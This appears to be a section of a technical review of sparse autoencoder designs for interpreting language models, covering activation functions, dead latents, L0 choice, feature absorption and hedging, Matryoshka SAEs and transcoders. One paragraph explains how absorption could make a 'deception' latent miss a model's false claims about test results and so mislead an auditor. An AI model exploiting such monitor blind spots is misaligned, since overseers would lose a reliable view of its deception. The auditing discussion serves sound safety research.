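Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained this version directly. Each latent has its own learned threshold θ, and the penalty counts active latents instead of summing their values:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_0$$

For the single latent above, keeping the full value a now adds λ to the loss, and setting it to zero adds a². Whenever a is greater than √λ, keeping a without any shrinkage minimizes the loss.

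The threshold has the same problem as the gate. On any one token, a tiny change in θ almost never switches a latent on or off, so the derivative is zero. But the loss averaged over all tokens does change smoothly, because some tokens have pre-activations right at the threshold. The gradient of this average loss for latent i is

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \;\big|\; \pi_i = \theta_i\,\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

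where d_i is the latent's dictionary direction, π_i is its pre-activation and p_i(θ_i) is the density of tokens at the threshold. The expected value is the increase in reconstruction error from switching the latent off on those tokens, and λ is the penalty saved. If the increase is larger than λ, training lowers the threshold.

The group estimated this gradient with a straight-through estimator, which uses an artificial derivative. When z is within a narrow window of width ε around θ, training uses −θ/ε as the derivative of JumpReLU with respect to θ, and −1/ε as the derivative of the on-off count. Outside the window, both are zero. The estimates are noisy if the window is too narrow, because few tokens fall inside it, and biased if it is too wide.

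On Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 latents, JumpReLU SAEs damaged the model's predictions less than Gated SAEs did at the same L0, and matched or slightly outperformed TopK SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. Such latents tend to be hard to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

### TopK and BatchTopK SAEs

TopK is simpler, and needs no sparsity penalty at all. Gao and colleagues took it from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey. The encoder keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero:

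$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(x - b_d)\big), \qquad L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

With TopK, the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k instead of tuning λ. The k surviving latents get an ordinary gradient and the others get none. The loss doesn't penalize large values, so there should be no shrinkage. To check, the group fixed which latents were on and searched for the values that gave the best reconstruction. These were higher on average than the original values in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. TopK also reconstructed better than ReLU at the same L0, and the gap grew with dictionary size.

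TopK SAEs use exactly k latents for every token, however much or little its activation contains, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably suboptimal. They also overfit to k, so reconstruction gets worse if many more latents are allowed to be active after training. Adding a second loss term computed with 4k latents fixes this but makes performance at k slightly worse.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the number of active latents vary between tokens. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n tokens, so k is only the average per token. After training, they replace this selection with a fixed threshold so that a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in its batch. The threshold is the smallest surviving value in a batch, averaged over many batches. The result is a JumpReLU SAE in which all latents share one threshold.

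Here is how the activation functions treat the same five pre-activations, with made-up thresholds for JumpReLU:

| Latent | Pre-activation | ReLU | JumpReLU threshold | JumpReLU | TopK (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU leaves four latents on, including the weak latent 4. JumpReLU and TopK each leave two on, but not the same two. JumpReLU drops latent 2 and keeps the weaker latent 3 because latent 2 has a higher threshold.

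If a second token has pre-activations of 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.7, TopK has to keep the 0.4 to reach two latents. BatchTopK with k = 2 keeps the four largest of the ten values, which are 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one.

In one BatchTopK SAE, the number of active latents per token ranged from 1 to more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were beginning-of-text markers, whose activations carry little information. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma, it reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every L0 they tried, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at the lowest L0, 16.

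### Dead latents

In most of these designs, a latent that is off on a token gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. A latent that is off on every token therefore has no direct way to improve and usually stays dead. This becomes a serious problem in large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They also point out that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were alive.

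Researchers still use resampling, Bricken and colleagues' method of restarting dead latents. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which studies a network that generates molecules, restarted dead latents every ten passes through the data, replacing at most 2% of the dictionary each time.

Gao and colleagues relied on two other remedies. The first is tied initialisation: each latent's detector starts out parallel to its dictionary direction, so that the latent initially detects the same pattern it adds to the output. The two can then move apart during training. The second is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which trains dead latents to reproduce the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂:

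$$L_{\text{total}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{32}\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

Here ê is the decoder's output from only the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them. A latent counts as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute needed for training, because it reuses the encoder's output. With both remedies, only 7% of latents were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4, though that is still more than a million latents.

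JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents on Gemma 2 9B without resampling or an auxiliary loss. But Shi and colleagues note that a low fraction of dead latents shows only that the SAE uses its dictionary.

### Why L0 matters in itself

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value. If an SAE has fewer active latents than the activation has features, it can reconstruct the activation better by mixing features together. Comparing designs by their reconstruction at a fixed L0 instead treats any low enough L0 as acceptable.

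The smallest example has two perpendicular features, each with strength 1 when present. Feature 1 occurs alone 40% of the time, both features occur together 40% of the time, and neither occurs the remaining 20%. The SAE can use only one latent per token. A latent pointing exactly along feature 1 has a squared error of 0 when that feature is alone and 1 when both are present, for an average of 0.4 over all tokens. A latent that mixes features 1 and 2 in a ratio of 60 to 40 has squared errors of 0.31 and 0.08 in those two cases, for an average of 0.15. Training to minimize error therefore leads to the mixed latent.

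The same thing happened in a larger simulation with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, but the mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, but many latents were still correct.

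The latents mixed only correlated features. If two features tended to occur together, each one's latent included some of the other. If they tended not to occur together, each latent included a negative amount of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

They also prove that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low, so training will move away from it. The proof covers a simplified SAE with no offsets and predicts positive mixing whenever two features sometimes occur together, whatever their correlation. So it doesn't explain the negative mixing in the experiments or the absence of mixing between uncorrelated features.

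Real models come with no known number of active features, so the pair looked for a symptom of mixing. If many latents have absorbed some of the same features, their dictionary directions should be more alike. They measured this with the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the m latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

In the simulation, it was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and SAEs with an L0 near that value also did best at sparse probing on more than 100 tasks. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they recommend an L0 of 200–250. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

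This is good evidence that an L0 of 20 or 50 can be too low, but weaker evidence for a single correct value. Some curves were nearly flat over a wide range above 200. On the same layer of Gemma, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK and at 250–300 for JumpReLU. The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. In the simulation, it fell from 11 to about 7.6 when the SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 features. A single average L0 can also be too high for some latents and too low for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of this in a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750, and suspect that JumpReLU does better at high L0 because each latent has its own threshold.

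Gao and colleagues had already found a related trade-off. As L0 rose, simple token patterns described the latents less well, but single latents predicted labelled properties better, until L0 became too high. Researchers may have favoured a low L0 partly because it makes a dictionary easier to read.

### Choosing L0, or letting it vary

TopK and BatchTopK fix L0 in advance. With JumpReLU, researchers used to train several SAEs with different values of λ and keep the one closest to the L0 they wanted. Rajamanoharan's group showed that a different penalty can aim for a target directly:

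$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|f\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead built a controller that measures L0 during training and adjusts λ until L0 reaches the target. Both methods make fair comparisons easier, but neither helps researchers choose the target.

*Sparse but Wrong* tests a way to choose L0 automatically by lowering it during training until c_dec stops falling. The search has to start from a high L0. In the simulation, an SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 still learned the right features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 never fully recovered. The method worked well on simulated data but needed a lot of tuning on real language models.

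A JumpReLU training method that Anthropic published in 2025 may make the exact choice matter less. It replaces the count of active latents with a smooth function that levels off as a latent's value grows, and it lets the threshold's artificial gradient reach the rest of the SAE. It also adds a small penalty that pushes dead latents back towards their thresholds. In the simulation, a wide range of λ values gave an L0 close to the true one.

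Other researchers choose a different number of latents for each input. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, had GPT-4.1-mini score passages for complexity from 0 to 10 and trained a linear probe to predict the score from the language model's activations. An S-shaped function then converts the predicted score c into k:

$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}{1 + e^{-s(\tilde{c} - 0.5)}}$$

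Here c̃ is the score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and s sets how steep the curve is. In Yao and colleagues' example from Pythia-160M, k ranged from 103 for the simplest passages to 394 for the most complex. They report better reconstruction than SAEs with a fixed k across ten models. But a passage that GPT-4.1-mini rates as complex doesn't necessarily contain more of another model's features. And 394 active latents is not very sparse, since it is more than half of the 768 dimensions in Pythia-160M's residual stream.

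*SoftSAE* (2026) does not use the complexity scores. It replaces the hard selection of the top k with a smooth approximation, so that it can learn during training how many latents each input needs. Its reconstructions are competitive with strong alternatives, and it uses more latents on more complex inputs. However, it needs more compute, and the switch from smooth to hard selection during training is delicate.

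### What researchers use in 2026

None of these adaptive methods has replaced the simpler designs. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five public collections of SAEs. Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope use TopK, while Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and the paper's own SAEs for Qwen3 use JumpReLU. BatchTopK is common in smaller research projects. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests it alongside JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs.

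TopK gives an exact L0 from a single setting. BatchTopK gives an exact average L0 without forcing every token to use the same number of latents. JumpReLU needs no sorting and gives each latent its own threshold, but its L0 is harder to control. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google, 2025) used JumpReLU for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. It combined JumpReLU with the target-L0 penalty, Matryoshka training and a further penalty that stopped latents from firing too often.

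L0 values have stayed low. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) have an L0 of 50 or 100, and *SAEPO* (2026), which uses SAEs to guide reinforcement learning, sets it to 8 or 16. The estimate of about 200 comes from Gemma and Llama and may not hold for Qwen. However, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports scores for two BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen3-8B, trained with the same dictionary size and amount of data. The SAE with an L0 of 170 scored 0.738 on one-latent probing, and the one with 86 scored 0.703. Feature absorption was slightly worse at the higher L0, and description scores were almost the same.

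## Why do autoencoders split and merge concepts, and can training prevent it?

Many concepts are special cases of other concepts. Every comma is a punctuation mark, and the word "short" always starts with S. Sparsity constraints limit only how many latents are active, regardless of these relationships, so an SAE does better if it represents a comma with one latent instead of two. As a result, general latents can disappear from the dictionary or stop firing on some of the cases they should cover.

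### Splitting

A small dictionary may have one latent for punctuation marks. A larger dictionary may instead have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and researchers call this feature splitting. The direction of the comma latent then contains the general punctuation direction plus something specific to commas. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the model may still use the general concept, even though the larger dictionary has no latent for it.

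Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a clear case of splitting in Gemma Scope, Google's public SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on those that start with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a classifier for "starts with L" on the best single latent, then on the best two, and so on, and compared the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for a perfect classifier. The second latent raised the score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01.

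This split does little harm, because both latents are easy to find and some users may prefer to have them separate. But splitting uses up space in the dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues note that when Leask and colleagues doubled a dictionary's size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts.

The same pressure can merge unrelated concepts. If red triangles are common in the data, one latent for "red triangle" is sparser than separate latents for "red" and "triangle", even if the model represents colour and shape independently.

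### Absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice than splitting. The general latent stays in the dictionary and looks normal, but it doesn't fire in certain cases because more specific latents fire instead.

Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 if the token starts with S, and the second is 1 if the token is "short". "Sam" is then (1, 0) and "short" is (1, 1). In the ideal dictionary, latent 1 has (1, 0) as both its detector and its direction, and latent 2 has (0, 1) as both. In the absorbing dictionary, latent 1's detector is instead (1, −1) and latent 2's direction is (1, 1), while the other two vectors stay the same.

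| Token | Activation | Ideal latents | Absorbing latents | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | (1, 0) |
| short | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | (1, 1) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both tokens perfectly. In the phrase "Sam is short", an example from the post *looking for feature absorption automatically*, the ideal dictionary needs three active latents in total and the absorbing one needs two.

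Chanin and colleagues prove that the L1 penalty favours absorption whenever a specific feature occurs only together with a general one. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The expected sum of the two latents' activities is

$$p_{\text{general only}} + (2 - \delta)\, p_{\text{both}}$$

In their simulation, the general feature was present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%. Full absorption therefore lowers the sum from 0.30 to 0.25 and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The SAE they trained on this data did learn the absorbing solution, but when the same features occurred independently, it learned them all correctly.

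In the proof, the direction (1, 1) is longer than the others. If every direction has length one, latent 2 needs a value of 1.41 to reconstruct "short", which is still less than the total of 2 in the ideal dictionary. *C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) proves the result for directions of fixed length and extends it to TopK. TopK has no penalty to reduce, but absorption frees one of the k places, which the SAE can use to reconstruct something else.

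Absorption can also be partial. In another simulation, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. When both were present, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.

### How often it happens

In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent and has an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. Instead, "short" activates latent 1085, which fires on variants of that word.

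To test whether latent 1085 carries the spelling information, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations. The probe's direction for "starts with S" has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with latent 1085, about a fifth of its similarity with latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Deleting latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than deleting any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" part from latent 1085's direction, deleting the latent no longer had a significant effect.

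They used this test to define an absorption rate. Among tokens whose first letter the probe identifies correctly, it is the fraction on which no latent for that letter fires and one other latent clearly has the largest effect on the answer. This probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where the general latent fires weakly or where several specific latents jointly account for the absorption. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Rates were higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0.

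Absorption rates vary widely between SAEs. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák measured a mean rate of 3.2% on Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, with 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at an L0 of 445. Bussmann and colleagues measured 49% in a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

Most of this evidence comes from spelling, and it's unclear how well it carries over to other concepts. SAEBench uses a faster version of the test that, instead of deleting latents, checks whether a single other latent supplies most of the probe's direction. Dvořák applied both versions to capitalisation. The faster one flagged 12% of the candidate tokens, compared with 3% for random directions. The deletion test flagged none of 727 tokens in Gemma-2-2B and none of 273 in Gemma-2-9B. The effect is small and covers only one property, but it suggests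 that the standard score can count cases that don't affect the model's answer.

### What this means for an auditor

An auditor checking a model for deception might find a latent that fires on deceptive passages and label it "deceptive behaviour". The first version of *A is for Absorption* warns that such a latent may fail to fire in many cases of deception. For example, if the dictionary also has a latent for false claims about test results, the general latent could fail to fire on those claims, and the auditor would wrongly take this as evidence that the model is not being deceptive.

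The auditor wouldn't find the problem by reading the passages on which the latent fires, because absorption causes missed cases, not false alarms. To find missed cases, the auditor needs labelled examples of deception, and could use those to train a probe directly. On the first-letter task, no Gemma Scope latent did as well as the probe. Changing L0 doesn't solve this either, because latents from low-L0 SAEs missed many cases and those from high-L0 SAEs fired on many wrong tokens. Chanin and colleagues did not test a deception latent, so their spelling results don't show how often one would fail.

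### Hedging

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that small dictionaries have a different problem. If an SAE has room for only one of two correlated features, its latent will contain some of both. This hedging happens because the dictionary has too few latents. A low L0 also causes mixing, but by leaving too few latents active.

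Mixing lowers the reconstruction error for the same reason it does when L0 is low. In one simulation, a general feature occurred alone on 20% of inputs and together with a specific feature on another 5%. An SAE with a single latent learned the general feature plus about a quarter as much of the specific one.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case. The specific feature never occurs without the general one, so adding it to the general feature's detector doesn't make the latent fire more often. A stronger penalty also doesn't help with the negative mixing of features that tend not to occur together.

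To measure hedging in real SAEs, the group added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. Old latents that had contained parts of the newly added features should then lose those parts, so the group measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to fire on CSS, the code that sets a web page's appearance. The old latent that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages mainly use to link to CSS files.

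| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Which features have a latent | Both | Only one |
| What causes it | The sparsity constraint | The reconstruction loss |
| Effect on the latent | It misses some cases | It includes part of another feature |
| In a larger dictionary | Worse | Better |

Changing the dictionary size therefore reduces one problem but worsens the other. Real dictionaries almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features, so some hedging is likely in all of them.

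Specific latents can also lose out to a general one when the dictionary has room for both. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calls this absorption too, although here the general latent replaces the specific ones. Suppose k specific features are active at once, and each differs from their shared general direction by a perpendicular part of length α. With a penalty of λ per active latent, using all k specific latents costs kλ. Using only the general latent costs λ plus a squared error of kα². The general latent is cheaper when λ exceeds

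$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With two active features and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Zhang tested a consequence of this formula on SAEs for Pythia-160M, using families of words such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear". The dictionary directions followed the predicted ordering, including in families that Zhang held out for the final test.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues train its nested dictionaries with the loss

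$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from only the first m latents, and L_aux is the usual extra loss for dead latents. In the main experiment, the nested dictionaries in 𝓜 had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent isn't. The smallest dictionary must then reconstruct "short", which is (1, 1), without the "short" latent. The squared error is 1 if the "starts with S" latent fires, giving (1, 0), and 2 if absorption keeps it silent, giving (0, 0). Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it now increases the loss.

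The group first looked at a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, one fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", plus a latent for female names that covered both.

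They then trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

As in SAEBench, the Matryoshka SAEs also did well on sparse probing and on the less reliable SCR and TPP scores. Their latents were about as easy to describe as BatchTopK's. Most of their scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs' scores often fell. Training took about 50% longer with five nested dictionaries. For anyone who wants to search a dictionary for concepts, removing most of the measured absorption is well worth losing two points of explained variance.

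But each inner dictionary is a small SAE, and small SAEs hedge. The inner loss falls further if the general latent also points slightly towards its most common special cases. *Feature Hedging* therefore describes nesting as trading absorption for hedging. The two errors push the general latent's detector in opposite directions, since absorption subtracts specific features and hedging adds them. This means they can partly cancel out if each level of the loss has a suitable weight β_m:

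$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

In a simulation with one general feature and three specific ones, an inner weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, the group gave the full dictionary a weight of 1 and multiplied the weight by a constant for each successively smaller dictionary. A constant of about 0.75, which gives the smallest of five dictionaries a weight of 0.32, kept absorption low and did better than both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on probing, splitting and TPP. SCR was better with higher constants, which the group couldn't explain. One weight per level can't balance the two errors for every feature, because features differ in how often they occur together.

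Nesting also doesn't ensure that the same useful latents appear in every training run, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes.

### Methods from 2026

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, change the training text instead of the SAE. They give each token a 30% chance of being replaced with "..." before the language model reads the passage, then train the SAE on the resulting activations. They hoped this would break up frequent word combinations and give the SAE fewer chances to merge concepts that usually occur together.

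They tested this on Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents, for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Their absorption score goes up as absorption goes down:

| Model | Masking | L0 = 20 | L0 = 40 | L0 = 80 | L0 = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | No | 86.1 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| Pythia-160M | Yes | 88.5 | 93.5 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | 90.8 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Yes | 94.6 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 99.0 |

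Masking reduced absorption at every L0 on Pythia, but slightly increased it on Gemma at L0s of 80 and 160. Explained variance changed by at most about one percentage point. Masking also improved how well probes trained on the latents did on data unlike their training data, by 1.5 points on Pythia and 2.4 on Gemma, though probes on the raw activations still did better. These gains are small, and the group gives no error bars for the absorption scores. The explanation is also incomplete, because masking can separate words that often appear near each other but can't separate "short" from "starts with S", since the first implies the second.

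Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrain each latent's detector e_i and direction d_i so that e_i · d_i = 1. If an activation consists only of d_i at some strength, the detector then returns exactly that strength, before any offset. In ordinary SAEs, this product is near 1 for many latents and near 0 for many others, and the second group tends to be harder to interpret. To enforce the constraint, they train a free vector a_i and compute the detector from it:

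$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\, d_i$$

They tested ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on the same two language models, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Aligned training improved reconstruction at matched L0. In ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 latents, it cut the share of dead latents from around 20% to nearly zero. It also made SAEs trained from different random starts more alike. SCR improved at every L0 on Pythia, but on Gemma it improved only at L0 above about 110.

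Brzozowski and Chung report no scores for absorption or splitting, and there is no reason to expect the constraint to prevent absorption. In the absorbing dictionary for "Sam" and "short", latent 1 has the detector (1, −1) and the direction (1, 0), and latent 2 has the detector (0, 1) and the direction (1, 1). For each latent, the dot product of the detector and the direction is exactly 1, so aligned training would allow this solution.

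Two other methods target absorption more directly. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges latents in a tree and lets each one fire only if its parent fires. A latent for "short" placed under one for "starts with S" therefore can't fire in its place. During training, the method moves dead latents to parents that need more children. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels of the tree must reconstruct the activation on their own.

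Cao and colleagues added this requirement because firing together doesn't prove that two latents are related. In one of their SAEs, a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", also fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. Based only on when the two fired, the political latent looked like a special case of the time latent. They report that Tree SAEs match or beat existing designs on absorption and splitting, and find many more pairs of latents that are related in meaning. But each latent has only one parent. "Short" is also an adjective, for example, so a general adjective latent elsewhere in the tree could still fail to fire on it.

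Jin and colleagues add a penalty computed over a batch of tokens. It pairs each latent with the one whose direction is most similar, then adds the lengths of the two latents' activity vectors, which list their values on every token in the batch. Pairs with more similar directions get more weight. Suppose a batch has four words that start with S, followed by "short", and all directions have length one. The ideal latents have the values (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the absorbing ones have (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1.41).

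| | Ideal | Absorbing |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all values (L1) | 6 | 5.41 |
| Sum of the two lengths | 3.24 | 3.41 |

Unlike L1, which favours absorption here, the new penalty favours the ideal solution. The ideal directions are also perpendicular, so the penalty would give their pair no weight. Jin and colleagues report that the method reduces both splitting and absorption and preserves reconstruction. Their proof requires the general feature to be strong enough, relative to the specific one, on tokens where the general feature occurs alone. In SAEs with 65,536 latents, 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked met this condition. However, the penalty treats similar directions as a sign of redundancy, so it could discourage an SAE from keeping separate latents for distinct but closely related concepts.

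## Should an autoencoder copy a model's activations or its computation?

An SAE can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still lose the information that later layers use. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 10 or −10 with equal probability, the second is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and later layers use only the second. An SAE that reconstructs the first coordinate exactly and always returns 0 for the second explains 99% of the variance (100 out of 101), but removes the only information the later layers use. An SAE that reconstructs only the second coordinate exactly and returns 0 for the first explains 1% of the variance and leaves the model's output unchanged.

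Real activations are less extreme, but the ordinary SAE loss has the same flaw because it doesn't measure what later layers use. Some researchers therefore train SAEs to preserve the model's output, while others train a network to imitate part of the model's computation.

### Training on the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, put the SAE's reconstruction back into the language model during training and compared the model's predictions with its normal ones. Their "end-to-end" loss is

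$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \varphi\|f\|_1$$

Here y is the model's normal probability distribution for the next token, and ŷ is its distribution when the reconstruction replaces its activations. The KL divergence is zero when the two match and grows as they differ. The constant φ controls sparsity, as λ did before. The language model's weights stay fixed.

Nothing in this loss makes the reconstruction resemble the original activation. The SAE could therefore get the predictions right by sending later layers down a path they don't normally take. To discourage this, the group trained a second version that also penalizes differences in the activations of every later layer:

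$$L = L_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{N - \ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{N-1}\|\hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)}\|_2^2$$

N is the number of layers, ℓ is the layer where the SAE sits, and β sets the weight of the new term. The group compared three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that raised the model's prediction loss by similar amounts:

| Training loss | L0 | Live latents | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
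| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed fewer than half as many active latents as the ordinary one. With the same average number of active latents, both new versions raised the prediction loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. Giving the ordinary SAEs a larger dictionary or twice as much data didn't noticeably narrow the gap.

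The worry about different paths was justified. The plain end-to-end SAE pushed activations in later layers much further from their normal values, and training it from two different random starts produced quite different latents. Adding the extra term largely fixed both problems. The resulting latents were at least as easy to describe as an ordinary SAE's, but training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

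Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of this extra training is unnecessary. He trained SAEs in the ordinary way and switched to a mixture of KL divergence and reconstruction error for only the last 25 million tokens:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big)$$

He reset α on every batch so the two terms were equal in size. This short fine-tune removed 20–50% of the rise in prediction loss. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same amount of data when 40, 80 or 160 latents were active, but not when 20 were.

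A weight adjustment of only rank 2, which can change the SAE's weights along just two directions, captured more than half of the fine-tune's benefit. Other small corrections gave similar gains, but the gains didn't add up when the corrections were combined. This suggests that ordinary SAEs had already learned most of the latents they needed, and that their outputs had small errors that affected later layers. On SAEBench, the fine-tune improved probing and RAVEL for ReLU SAEs but lowered other scores, including SCR. The fine-tune takes little compute and makes an SAE less damaging to the model's predictions, but it doesn't reliably give better latents.

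### Transcoders

An end-to-end SAE still describes an activation. Many researchers want to find circuits, the chains of components through which a model produces a behaviour, so they need to know how features at one layer lead to features at another. This is difficult with SAEs because a latent before an MLP affects a latent after it through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the effect depends on the rest of the activation.

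A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP. It has the same parts as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad L = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - (W_d f + b_d)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$$

If latent i in one layer writes the direction d_i and latent j in a later layer has the detector e_j, the direct contribution of i to j is

$$f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

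Only the first factor depends on the text, since the second is a fixed connection strength computed from the weights. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. Researchers have since applied the method beyond language, as in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025).

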